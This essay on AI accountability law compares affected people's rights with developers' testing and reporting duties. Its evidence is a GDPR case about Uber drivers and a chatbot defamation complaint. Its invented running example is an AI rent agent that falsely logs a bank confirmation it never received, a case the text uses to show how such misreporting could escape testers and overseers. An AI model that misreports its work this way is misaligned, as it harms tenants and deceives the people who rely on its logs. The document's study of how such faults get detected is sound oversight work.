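# Rights for affected people and duties on developers: which brings dangerous AI behaviour to light

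## Two legal designs and how to compare them

The law has two main ways of making developers of artificial intelligence (AI) answerable for what their systems do. The first is to give rights to affected persons, meaning anyone a system harms or makes a decision about, whether or not they use it. Depending on the country, an affected person may be able to demand the data a company holds about them, an explanation of a decision, a human review, or damages. These are individual rights, which are legal powers that take effect only when the person invokes them. The second is to place ex ante duties on the developer. These are obligations fixed in advance, such as testing a model, documenting the results and reporting certain findings, and they apply whether or not anyone complains.

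Most statutes combine rights for individuals with duties on companies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, took effect in 2018 and is best known for its individual rights, but it also requires companies to assess risky uses of data beforehand. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, consist mainly of duties on companies.

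Scholars have compared designs of this kind for decades, usually by asking which prevents more harm at less cost. For AI, it also matters a good deal whether dangerous behaviour becomes known, how fast, and to whom, because the same model runs in many places and a fault found in one is a warning for the rest. Here, behaviour "surfaces" when someone outside the team that built the model learns of it and can act on it.

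### One harm, followed twice

Suppose a company that manages rented flats uses an AI agent, built on a developer's general-purpose model, to match incoming payments to tenants. When the connection to the bank drops, the agent should try again later, but sometimes it marks the rent as late and falsely writes in its log that the bank has confirmed this. The late mark passes to a tenant-screening agency, and months later a landlord turns an applicant down because of it.

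The late mark hurts the tenant, but the dangerous behaviour is the invented confirmation, because a model that falsely claims to have checked a rent payment may do the same with a drug dose or a gas valve.

Suppose the tenant asks the landlord for a reason, gets the agency's file, finds the late mark and compares it with a bank statement. The tenant then uses a right of access to request the management company's records. The company checks them, apologises and corrects the entry. Recourse, the practical chance to have a decision or harm examined, corrected or compensated, has worked for this tenant. But no AI behaviour has come to light, as the company put the entry down to a clerical slip and the developer has heard nothing.

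To get further, somebody has to establish which system caused the harm and whose it is (attribution). A tenant who suspects software can complain to a supervisory authority (a national data protection regulator under the GDPR), which may investigate or may consider the matter closed because the entry has been corrected. The tenant can also sue. If the case reaches discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions, the tenant gets the agent's logs and perhaps the developer's own notes on invented confirmations. The behaviour then comes to light, quite possibly years after the first false entry. If the parties settle before discovery, the logs may remain undisclosed.

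Now suppose the law requires the developer to test, before release, how the model behaves when its tools fail. Testers cut the connection to a simulated bank in 500 trial runs, and in 11 of them the agent reports a confirmation it never received. The developer reports this to a regulator under a reporting duty, or describes it in the system card, the report it publishes with the model. The detection lag (the time between a behaviour's first occurrence and when a given party learns of it) is a matter of weeks, and the behaviour is found before any tenant loses a flat.

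This route can also fail. The testers may not think to cut the connection, or they may read "confirmed with the bank" in a log and score the run as a success. A manager may decide that 11 runs in 500 fall below the reporting threshold. An outsider would see none of this, whereas the tenant at least knows about the refusal.

Liability, the obligation to pay for harm one has caused, shares features with both routes. It resembles an individual right because the victim starts the claim. If the claim rests on breach of a statute, the victim may also need a private right of action, which is the statute's permission for individuals, and not only officials, to sue. But liability can also influence developers before any harm occurs, as a duty would. A developer that expects to compensate people for false late marks has a reason to run the broken-connection test even if no law requires it.

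The threat of damages does not give the developer a reason to tell anyone what its tests find. The developer may fix a fault quietly, or leave it alone if the fix is expensive and tenants are unlikely to trace the problem. A claimant's lawyer would also look for internal test records in discovery, which gives a cautious company some reason not to write them. A duty to document removes that choice, so it can create records that a later lawsuit brings to light, even if no regulator ever reads them.

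### Shavell on liability and safety regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the law-and-economics scholar Steven Shavell named four factors that determine when a society should rely on the threat of damages and when on rules set beforehand: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might never be sued, and what each system costs to run.

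The mathematical companion piece, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), shows the logic most clearly. A firm spends an amount x on care. An accident then happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, and does harm h. The socially optimal level of care minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But the firm has assets of only y, and the chance that anyone sues after an accident is q. Under liability alone, the firm therefore minimises x + p(x)·q·min(h, y), as if the harm were q·min(h, y). A firm that could do $100,000 of damage, owns $60,000 and has a 50% chance of being sued will take the care appropriate to a harm of $30,000.

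A regulator can order care directly, so neither q nor y matters. But in the model it cannot tell one firm's h from another's, so it has to set a single standard, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the dangerous ones.

Shavell gives a numerical example in which harms are spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000. Liability alone does better than the best uniform standard when firms have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of suit, and also at $70,000 and 65%. At $60,000 and 50%, the standard does better. In the first two cases, using both tools together is better still, and the regulator can set a milder standard because the threat of damages pushes most firms beyond it. In the first case, required spending on care drops from about $86 to $70. The crossover points depend on the chosen figures and should not be applied to AI, but there too the case for relying on suits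 weakens as suits become less likely.

Shavell's four factors concern incentives to take care. Each also has implications for whether dangerous AI behaviour comes to light, although Shavell mostly leaves these unstated.

**Knowledge.** In ordinary accidents, private parties know the risks best. Shavell asks how much an authority could know about the chance that one particular tree in a backyard will hit a neighbour's garage. Environmental and medical risks often call for specialist knowledge that an authority can more easily assemble. An AI developer presumably knows more about its model than any regulator does, which taken alone favours liability. But knowing the risk is different from knowing that harm has happened. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, adds that liability draws on what victims know about harm, and so works well where they naturally observe how it comes about. Regulation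 may have the advantage where the state must make an effort to find this out. This is the closest Shavell's work comes to a prediction about surfacing. The invented tenant's case fits both conditions, because the late mark is easy to see but the false line in the log is hidden.

The model also assumes that somebody knows the risk. In its basic form the firm knows its own h, and in an extended form the regulator knows one part of the risk and the firm another. With a new AI model, perhaps nobody knows until someone runs the test. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, come closer to that situation, because they attribute part of the value of regulation to the information it generates in advance about how risky firms are. Their starting concern is different, though. They worry that courts make mistakes and that unpredictable lawsuits discourage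 useful business, so they would sometimes let compliance with a safety standard rule out liability altogether. Dangerous behaviour would then be less likely to come to light, because a developer that had passed the required test would face no discovery over a fault the test had missed. Shavell notes that the general legal principle is the opposite, and that meeting a regulatory requirement does not make a firm immune from suit.

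**Ability to pay.** Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a party "judgment proof" when it cannot pay in full what it legally owes. The usual concern is that such a firm takes too little care. Another effect is that few lawyers will spend years trying to get documents from a company that may be unable to pay. AI companies can end up in that position. Character.AI, a chatbot company that had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Futurism, 2026). A company may also have assets that claimants cannot reach.

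A defendant may escape suit because the harm is hard to trace to its source, appears only after many years, or is spread so thinly that no single person finds a lawsuit worthwhile. Shavell's example of harm that is hard to trace is a lung cancer that could come from a workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call this problem the disappearing defendant and distinguish it from the defendant who cannot pay. The distinction matters for bringing dangerous behaviour to light, because the press or an investigation can still expose a bankrupt company's conduct, but outsiders do not know whom to investigate when nobody has identified the defendant.

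Even a victim who knows whom to blame may have no reason to sue. Shavell points out that a claimant weighs the damages against the cost of suing, while the suit benefits society by deterring accidents. When the harm is smaller than the cost of a suit, nobody sues, however cheap prevention would have been. The information a suit reveals also benefits people other than the claimant. Everyone else who uses the rent agent would gain from seeing its logs in court, but the tenant receives nothing for providing them.

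**Administrative cost.** Liability costs money only after harm has occurred, whereas regulators and testers must be paid either way. Liability claims are expensive, though, and Shavell cites estimates of a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. The saving when nobody sues also comes with less information about the system. A year without lawsuits may mean that the system is safe or only that nobody has noticed any harm, while a test that finds no fault at least shows that someone checked.

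Shavell concluded that societies had divided the work fairly sensibly, leaving typical accidents mainly to liability and regulating large hazards to health and the environment. False late marks have features of both. Each is a small private injury of the sort courts have always handled, but as a group they are more like pollution, because their source is hidden and the losses are too small and scattered to be worth a suit. If the developer was also short of money, three of the four factors would favour regulating the group, while the fourth, the developer's better knowledge, would favour liability.

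### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists had a similar argument about government agencies, which dealt more directly with how an overseer finds things out. In the early 1980s, many of them thought that the US Congress neglected to supervise the agencies it had created. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) replied that their colleagues were looking for the wrong kind of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activity on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, object to them and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

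On this account, legislators sensibly prefer alarms. When they patrol, they spend much of their time on conduct that troubles nobody, and because they can only check a sample, they miss some of the conduct that does. An alarm directs them to a violation that somebody cares about, and the people who raise it do much of the work.

Applied to AI, the argument favours individual rights. A regulator with fifty staff cannot follow every conversation and automated decision, but millions of affected people are already there. If the argument is right, complaints will reveal more problems per hour of a regulator's time than inspections will, provided the people harmed can tell that something is wrong. When they can't, complaints won't help, and only someone who looks for the fault will find it.

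An overseer may not learn the truth even after an alarm has gone off. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, described two camps. One assumed that expert officials would systematically use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating a power amounted to giving it up. The other assumed that oversight was enough to prevent this. A regulator who puts a tenant's complaint to an AI developer is in much the same position as those legislators, because the regulator has to judge an explanation from the party that understands the system best.

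The analogy is loose in one important respect, because Congress did its own patrolling, while under many testing duties the developer patrols itself and reports its findings to the authority. In *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking*, Wolff, Lehr and Yoo (2024) compared the GDPR with the draft AI Act. They expected trouble because the draft relied heavily on companies to assess their own risks, and enforcers may lack the technical skill to check those assessments. This was a forecast based on experience with data protection, as the AI Act had not yet been enforced.

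### A worked example with invented numbers

Both theories treat the chance that anyone notices a harm as a single quantity, but it helps to split it into steps. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) models accountability as a chain of states, from a request for an explanation through a response, a debate, a judgment and a sanction to an update of the system, with a probability for each step. The same approach works for the earlier steps, from a harm to the first complaint. All the figures below are made up.

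Suppose the rent agent puts a false late mark on 10,000 tenants, and 10% of them, or 1,000 people, notice. Of those, 5%, or 50 people, attribute the mark to the model rather than to a clerk or the bank. If 1% of those 50 complain to someone who could act, the expected number of complaints is 0.5. Each tenant has a 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 20,000, chance of complaining. If the tenants act independently, the chance of at least one complaint is 1 − (1 − 0.00005)^10,000, or about 39%. The chance that the error comes to light is lower, because one complaint may not be enough and the recipient may not take it seriously.

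On the other route, a test before release catches the fault 60% of the time, and the developer reports half of what the test catches, so the fault surfaces with probability 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. If a stricter law raises reporting to 90%, that probability rises to 54%. If both routes are open and independent, the fault stays hidden only when both fail. The first route fails with probability 0.61 and the second, under the stricter law, with probability 0.46, so the fault surfaces with probability 1 − (0.61 × 0.46), or about 72%.

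| Assumptions | Complaints | Test and report | At least one route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reports half of its findings | 39% | 30% | 58% |
| Developer reports 90% of its findings | 39% | 54% | 72% |
| As above, but no tenant can notice | 0% | 54% | 54% |
| Tenants can notice, but nobody tests for the fault | 39% | 0% | 39% |
| Developer reports 90%, and 100,000 tenants are affected | 99% | 54% | over 99% |

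The share of dangerous behaviour that the complaint route brings to light is the product of three shares, so it is zero if any of them is zero. If nobody can notice the harm, the route finds nothing, however easy the complaint form is, however generous the damages are and however many people the fault reaches. The testing route also finds nothing when the behaviour is one that nobody thought to test.

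Lawmakers can overlook things in the same way. Wolff and colleagues recall that the AI Act proposed in 2021 treated generative AI mainly as a source of deepfakes and required little beyond transparency. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by December 2023 negotiators had agreed on extra requirements for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. People can, however, complain about kinds of harm that no drafter foresaw.

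With ten times as many tenants, a complaint becomes almost certain, while the test is no better than before. But the test is run before anyone is harmed, and complaints come only afterwards. If 1 in 20,000 falsely marked tenants complains, 20,000 people on average would be falsely marked before the first complaint arrived.

The 72% figure assumes that testers and tenants catch faults independently of each other, which is doubtful here. The false line in the log could fool a tester as easily as it fools the management company. If most of the faults that testers miss are also ones that tenants cannot trace, the combined figure falls towards 54%.

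The example also shows how small Shavell's q can become. Suppose each late mark costs its tenant $1,000, so that the total harm is $10 million. If every complaint led to full compensation, the developer could expect to pay $500. When a legal route brings few harms to light, developers have little to fear from it, so liability has less effect in advance as well as afterwards. Shavell gives the textbook correction, which is to divide the damages by the probability of being held liable. Here that would mean awarding $20 million to a single tenant. Even if a court would do this, calculating the sum requires knowing how many harms went unnoticed, and nobody knows that.

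### Who argues for which design

Few scholars want only one of the two designs. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone is among the sharper critics of individual rights but also wants more lawsuits. In *The Privacy Fallacy* (2023), Cofone observes that cases with one perpetrator and one victim barely exist in the personal data economy. Rights of access and correction may work between a patient and a doctor, but Cofone argues that they are inadequate for opaque corporate practices on a vast scale.

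Cofone instead proposes mandatory rules that apply whether or not the user agrees, address systemic harm, and govern substance rather than procedure, combined with liability when a risk turns into harm. Cofone argues that procedural rules turn into checklists, which burden companies and still leave people underprotected.

That criticism also applies beyond data protection, because a duty to test, document and report is largely procedural. A substantive rule for the rent agent would forbid anyone to deploy a model that invents confirmations more often than a set rate. This would protect tenants better than a filing requirement, but it would bring little dangerous behaviour to light unless someone also had to measure and disclose the rate. The paperwork that Cofone distrusts is therefore useful here, though it may not be elsewhere.

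Kaminski (2024), a law professor at the University of Colorado, responds to Cofone's book in *Data Protection*, agreeing with most of it but defending individual rights as necessary, though not sufficient. This is partly because liability can force disclosure when regulators have grown too close to the companies they supervise, and can draw attention to badly regulated conduct. An individual's claim also brings in a court, which may read the law more boldly than an agency would. Kaminski is therefore less enthusiastic about the AI Act, which Cofone presents as a better model, because it has no private right of action and leaves much of the content of its rules for high-risk systems to standard-setting bodies.

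*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how affected people fare. It analyses 43 cases in which people made specific demands of those who build, deploy or govern AI. Individuals usually came forward when the harm was tangible and fell on identifiable people. When the harm was diffuse or hard to attribute, public-interest groups tended to act on behalf of whole populations. The organisations they challenged often denied responsibility, disputed the harm or kept the system closed to scrutiny. The outcome depended partly on whether the harm was tangible and attributable.

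This fits the worked example, in which attribution is one of the steps that few cases get past, and it suggests a way to get more cases through. A tenants' association that collected late marks from many buildings might raise the share of correct attributions from 5% to 20%, which would raise the chance of a complaint from 39% to about 86%. But Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, high-impact disputes, found through press reports, earlier research and a public database of AI incidents, so all of those harms had already been noticed. The study can show what happens after someone raises an alarm, but it cannot count the cases in which nobody did.

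### Five questions for every case

The probabilities in real cases are seldom known, but the cases leave a record of who knew what and when. Asking the same five questions about each case is enough to compare them.

1. **Who noticed first?** It may have been an affected person, the developer's own staff, a company using the system or an outside researcher. Noticing a harm counts separately from noticing the behaviour behind it, as the tenant with the late mark shows.
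2. **How long did it take?** Detection lag has to be measured for each party. A developer may learn of a fault within days, a regulator after months and the people harmed never.
3. **Who attributed the behaviour?** Somebody had to connect the harm to a particular system and its maker. Whether that took a lawsuit, a technical investigation or an admission by the developer says a good deal about which legal powers were doing the work.
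4. **What became public?** A confidential report to a regulator surfaces a behaviour without informing anyone else who runs the same model. A settlement may compensate the victim and leave the documents sealed.
5. **What changed?** Pi and colleagues separate restitution for an individual from changes to the system and from reform of policy, and they also count cases in which little or nothing happened. Kun regards an update to the system as the real purpose of accountability, with sanctions as a means to it. By that measure the tenant's corrected record is no change at all, because the agent will write the same false line the next time the connection drops.

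## Uber and Ola drivers who demanded their data

The tenant in the invented case used a right of access alone and only got an entry corrected. From 2020, drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used the same right together, with support from a union and lawyers. They could also identify the system responsible more easily, because a driver whose app stops offering work knows whose system it is. The company that built the system also runs it and keeps the records. These conditions make the drivers' case a favourable test of whether individual rights can expose how an automated system behaves.

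### What the GDPR lets a person demand

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation whether it holds data about them and get a copy. The organisation normally has a month to reply. If it makes certain automated decisions about them, they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly agreed. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person reach a human, give their view and contest the decision.

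The right to an explanation largely depends on Article 22. If a company can show that an employee made the decision, the article doesn't apply and the company usually doesn't have to explain the logic. Much of the litigation over deactivated drivers was therefore about whether Uber's staff had really made the decisions.

### Three lawsuits in Amsterdam

Uber and Ola both had Dutch companies, so drivers who worked mainly in Britain could sue in Amsterdam. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data, brought three cases in support of members of the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). In one, six Uber drivers wanted to know how the app matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated ratings (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). In another, Ola drivers asked about a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile" (WageIndicator's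 case summary, *April 2023*). The third involved four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud.

Uber and Ola argued that the drivers were abusing the right of access. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reported that the Amsterdam District Court rejected this argument in March 2021, holding that the requests were not abusive just because the drivers also wanted evidence for legal disputes with the platforms. The court also ordered Ola to explain the logic of one fully automated decision. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), no Dutch court had previously recognised a right to such an explanation.

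The four drivers with closed accounts lost their case, however. WageIndicator's *March 2021* explains that Uber's software flagged suspicious behaviour, but two employees of its risk team had to agree before Uber closed an account. The district court accepted this without questioning it.

On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's review was little more than a "purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers, a set of London barristers, which quotes the ruling. For three of the four drivers, Uber had not shown that its reviewers had the information and authority to change the outcome, and nobody had heard the drivers' side. In the linked cases, the court also treated ride allocation, pricing, driver ratings and fraud probability scores as automated decisions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

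The court ordered Uber to give the drivers enough information to understand why they had lost their accounts, including the factors behind the decision and the weight given to each. It also ruled that trade secrets could not justify withholding the information needed to explain an algorithmic decision (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

Uber did not hand over the logic behind the decisions, and supplied only more detail about the human review that the court had already dismissed, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from the union ADCU. Uber argued that saying more would endanger its security and trade secrets, and tried to reopen the question of whether the decisions had been automated. On October 5, 2023, the district court found that Uber had failed to comply in two drivers'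 cases. The penalty had reached €584,000, or €4,000 a day for 146 days, and was still growing. The judge thought that Uber might be withholding information to protect its revenue model. ADCU was on the drivers' side, but Eurofound, an EU agency, records the same penalty.

After about three years in court, the drivers had established that in three cases out of four, Uber could not show any meaningful check on its fraud flags. They still did not know what had triggered the flags, and nobody outside Uber knew how often the flags were wrong, which is what other drivers would most need to know. An Article 15 request is a poor way to find out the error rate, because it entitles people to information about themselves, not about others the software has flagged.

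### Credit scores and trade secrets

The drivers dealt with one company, but often one company produces a score and another acts on it, as with the tenant-screening agency and the landlord. The EU Court of Justice ruled on that situation in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023.

SCHUFA is Germany's main credit bureau. A person who had been refused a loan asked it for an explanation and received the score and a general outline of the method. SCHUFA withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be left without an explanation, because the bank would owe one it could not give and the bureau, which could explain the score, would have no duty to do so. In November 2025 a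 German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, settled more of what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not.

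The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access when it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This is less absolute than the Amsterdam ruling, since a regulator may see the logic while the applicant does not. That could be enough to bring dangerous behaviour to light if the regulator looks beyond the individual case.

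These rulings would help the tenant in the invented case. If the landlord relied heavily on the screening agency's score, the agency would have to explain it, and might say that the application would have succeeded without the late mark. But the agency couldn't explain that the mark came from a false line in the management company's log, because it has never seen that line.

### The French complaint and the Dutch fines

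In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained about Uber to the CNIL, the French supervisory authority, on behalf of more than 170 French drivers, and it added to the complaint in 2021, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). This case also arose from access requests. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, for Reuters, reports that the Swiss group PersonalData.io had helped the drivers seek data about the algorithms that affected their work. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

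The first fine, of €10 million in December 2023, concerned the process for requesting data. According to a statement that SecurityWeek quotes, the request form was deep in the app and spread across several menus. The decision, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), adds that Uber gave the drivers its guidance notes only in English. The Star's *Dutch watchdog fines Uber 10 million euros over privacy regulations infringement* (2024) reports Uber's reply that the regulator had dismissed most of the drivers' claims and found a few "low impact" issues. A second fine, of €290 million in July 2024, was for sending drivers' data outside the EU.

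Only the third decision, in August 2026, dealt with how the software treated drivers. The authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about them. Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud. Low customer ratings led to temporary blocks and, if the ratings stayed low, to permanent ones, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

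Uber has appealed. It denies ever automating a permanent deactivation and calls the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and one reason for deactivation. It also excludes temporary blocks for suspected fraud, which Uber says were usually brief.

This is close to the "fire alarm" that McCubbins and Schwartz described, in which an overseer learns from complaints where to look. About 170 people in one country prompted an investigation into conduct across Europe, and the regulator did not have to prove its case from one driver's file. But the finding on automated blocking came six years after the complaint, and Uber had already stopped the practice by then. The fine does not compensate the drivers, and PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

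### What 258 drivers' records showed together

A pay system can treat a whole workforce worse without making any apparent error in a single driver's case. To see whether that had happened, Binns, Stein and colleagues at Oxford pooled and analysed the records of 258 British drivers in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The drivers had authorised Worker Info Exchange to make access requests to Uber for them and had volunteered the results.

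Uber used to pay drivers by time and distance and keep a fixed commission, at first 20% of the fare and later 25%. In February 2023 it began to introduce "dynamic pricing" in London, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip. Uber also stopped showing drivers what the passenger had paid, and barred them from asking. But its responses to drivers' data access requests still included the fare.

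Each response consisted of 40 to 45 files, with no number to link a payment to a trip, so Binns and colleagues matched the two by timestamp and divided the driver's payment by the fare. They calculated hourly pay in two ways. The first counts all the time a driver is logged in and available, which is how a British employment tribunal defined working time. The second, which Uber prefers, counts time only from when the driver accepts a job.

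| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, including waiting time (adjusted for inflation) | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, excluding waiting time (adjusted for inflation) | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's revenue per driver hour on a trip, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after it. The last row compares January 2020–February 2022 with March 2023–October 2024.

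Real hourly pay fell by 14% under the tribunal's definition of working time. It fell by only 3% under Uber's definition, which excludes waiting, because much of the loss came from longer unpaid waits. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

Uber had said that its share of fares was stable, and the mean did stay at 25%. But Uber was taking more than half of some fares and losing money on others, and it tended to take a larger share of the expensive ones. This explains how its revenue per driver hour could rise by 38% while its mean share stayed the same. A driver could not have worked this out from one week's earnings or from the average that Uber quoted.

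The study also tested whether experienced drivers could still predict what a trip would pay. A statistical model trained on 2021 trips explained 84% of the variation in pay in 2022. A model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay less accurately than guessing the average. Binns and colleagues conclude that dynamic pricing made drivers' earlier knowledge much less useful. This is their least convincing finding, because a model trained on 2017 trips still explained 79% of the variation in 2023. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from an unstable model rather than the new prices.

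The drivers who sign up with Worker Info Exchange may have had more trouble with Uber than most of its roughly 100,000 drivers in Britain. Changes in demand or an influx of new drivers could also explain part of the drop in hourly pay. The figures on Uber's share of each fare are more reliable, since they follow directly from how Uber set the two prices.

### Do such rights burden individuals and miss systemic harm?

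Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale made the best-known case against relying on such rights in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), written before the GDPR took effect. They argued that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use a right to an explanation, and warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a remedy that few can use gives everyone false comfort. They put more hope in duties such as impact assessments and certification. Daniel Solove added in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* (2023) that people cannot exercise their rights against every organisation that holds their data. He also argued that rights can play only a supporting part because many privacy problems are systemic, and people's data is so interrelated that one person's choices affect others.

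The drivers' experience largely confirms what these critics say about the burden. Binns and colleagues report that getting Uber to answer often took complaints to regulators and legal representation, and that the answers were unreadable until the researchers wrote software to process them. The project took two years and relied on an organisation that already had the drivers' trust. Many people would not start such a process. PPC Land describes a survey by the Dutch regulator in which nearly two in five residents did not know that they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision.

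The drivers' case counts against the claim that rights miss systemic harm, because their pooled records revealed a pattern across a whole workforce. People's data is interrelated, as Solove says, though here that helped the drivers. One system set everyone's pay, so each driver's file was also evidence of how the others were treated. Pasquale, in *Data Access and AI Explainability*, argues more generally that unions, journalists and campaign groups can use access requests to expose troubling practices.

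The useful evidence came from the plain copy of the data. The right to an explanation, on which Edwards and Veale concentrated, had produced a court order and a growing penalty but little information. Unfair pay shows up in payment records, so researchers can find it without seeing the algorithm.

But this success depended on conditions that are often missing. The drivers knew they all worked under the same system, and a union and a non-profit collected their files. People turned down for a flat by the same screening software do not usually know of each other. The company also decides what the files contain. In February 2022 the field that had shown the passenger's fare began to show something else, and the study has no figures for Uber's share over the following year. Binns and colleagues cite a Colorado law under which drivers see the fare before accepting a ride. They think regulation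 or collective agreements should require platforms to disclose more, and Edwards and Veale would probably agree.

### The digital omnibus

In late November 2026 the EU was considering narrowing these rights but had not yet done so. The European Commission had proposed a "digital omnibus" in November 2025, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws that it presents as simplification. The member states agreed their position on October 21, 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Final talks can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Parliament was still debating in mid-November.

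The Commission's text would give companies more room to refuse an access request that serves a purpose other than data protection, such as collecting evidence for an employment dispute. The Amsterdam court rejected that ground for refusal in 2021. Companies could presumably also use it against requests meant to provide data for a pooled audit. The proposal would also change Article 22 so that a company could treat automated decisions as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made them.

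Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied these changes to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola, in a study for the European Trade Union Institute. According to Turki, they conclude that the workers would have found it harder to win. The institute takes a side in this dispute, and the proposed text may still change. But the study's conclusion about access requests is convincing, because the drivers openly wanted evidence and Uber and Ola had good reason to use any legal ground for refusal.

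### The five questions

1. **Who noticed first?** The drivers did, apart from Uber itself, which had set the rules. They noticed closed accounts at once. Some also suspected that Uber was taking more than 25%, because they had asked passengers what they paid.
2. **How long did it take?** The Dutch regulator ruled on automated blocking eight years after the earliest conduct in the case. Dynamic pricing reached London in February 2023, and the pooled study appeared in June 2025, a little over two years later.
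3. **Who attributed the behaviour?** Everyone knew that the system was Uber's. The hard part was to prove that software and not staff had made the decisions, which took an appeal court in one case and a regulator in the other.
4. **What became public?** The judgments, the regulator's findings and the study's code and data did. The factors behind the fraud flags and their weights had not reached the drivers by October 2023, six months after the court ordered Uber to disclose them.
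5. **What changed?** Uber stopped the automated blocking, according to the Dutch regulator. In December 2024 it began to show drivers its average share of their fares each week, though not trip by trip. Worker Info Exchange uses the pay findings in its campaigns, but they do not in themselves oblige Uber to pay anyone differently.

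## Complaints about chatbots to European data protection authorities

Uber's drivers could show how its software treated them because Uber kept a record of every trip. Someone whom a chatbot describes falsely usually has no such record to request. The model generates each answer anew, so its developer can search every file it holds on a person without finding the false statement. The person may never learn of the statement, because the answer goes to whoever asked.

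The GDPR still applies to such answers, and European supervisory authorities have handled chatbot cases since 2023. Some cases began with a complaint from the person concerned, and Italy's authority opened others on its own initiative. In early 2026, a public outcry over sexualised images from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, led to another inquiry.

### A murder that never happened

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. But it correctly gave his home town and the number of sons he had, and it was close on the age gap between the two it said he had killed. Anyone who knew Holmen slightly might have recognised these details and believed the rest.

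Holmen wrote to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and got a template reply. On March 20, 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint on his behalf in Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU. The complaint relies on the accuracy principle, under which a company must take every reasonable step to erase or correct false personal data. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to make OpenAI delete the answer and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. OpenAI had meanwhile released a version of ChatGPT that searches the web, and noyb accepted that this might make the story less likely to recur.

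The complaint rests on one conversation. That conversation proves that the model could invent a murder and attribute it to a real man, but it doesn't show how often the model did this or to how many other people.

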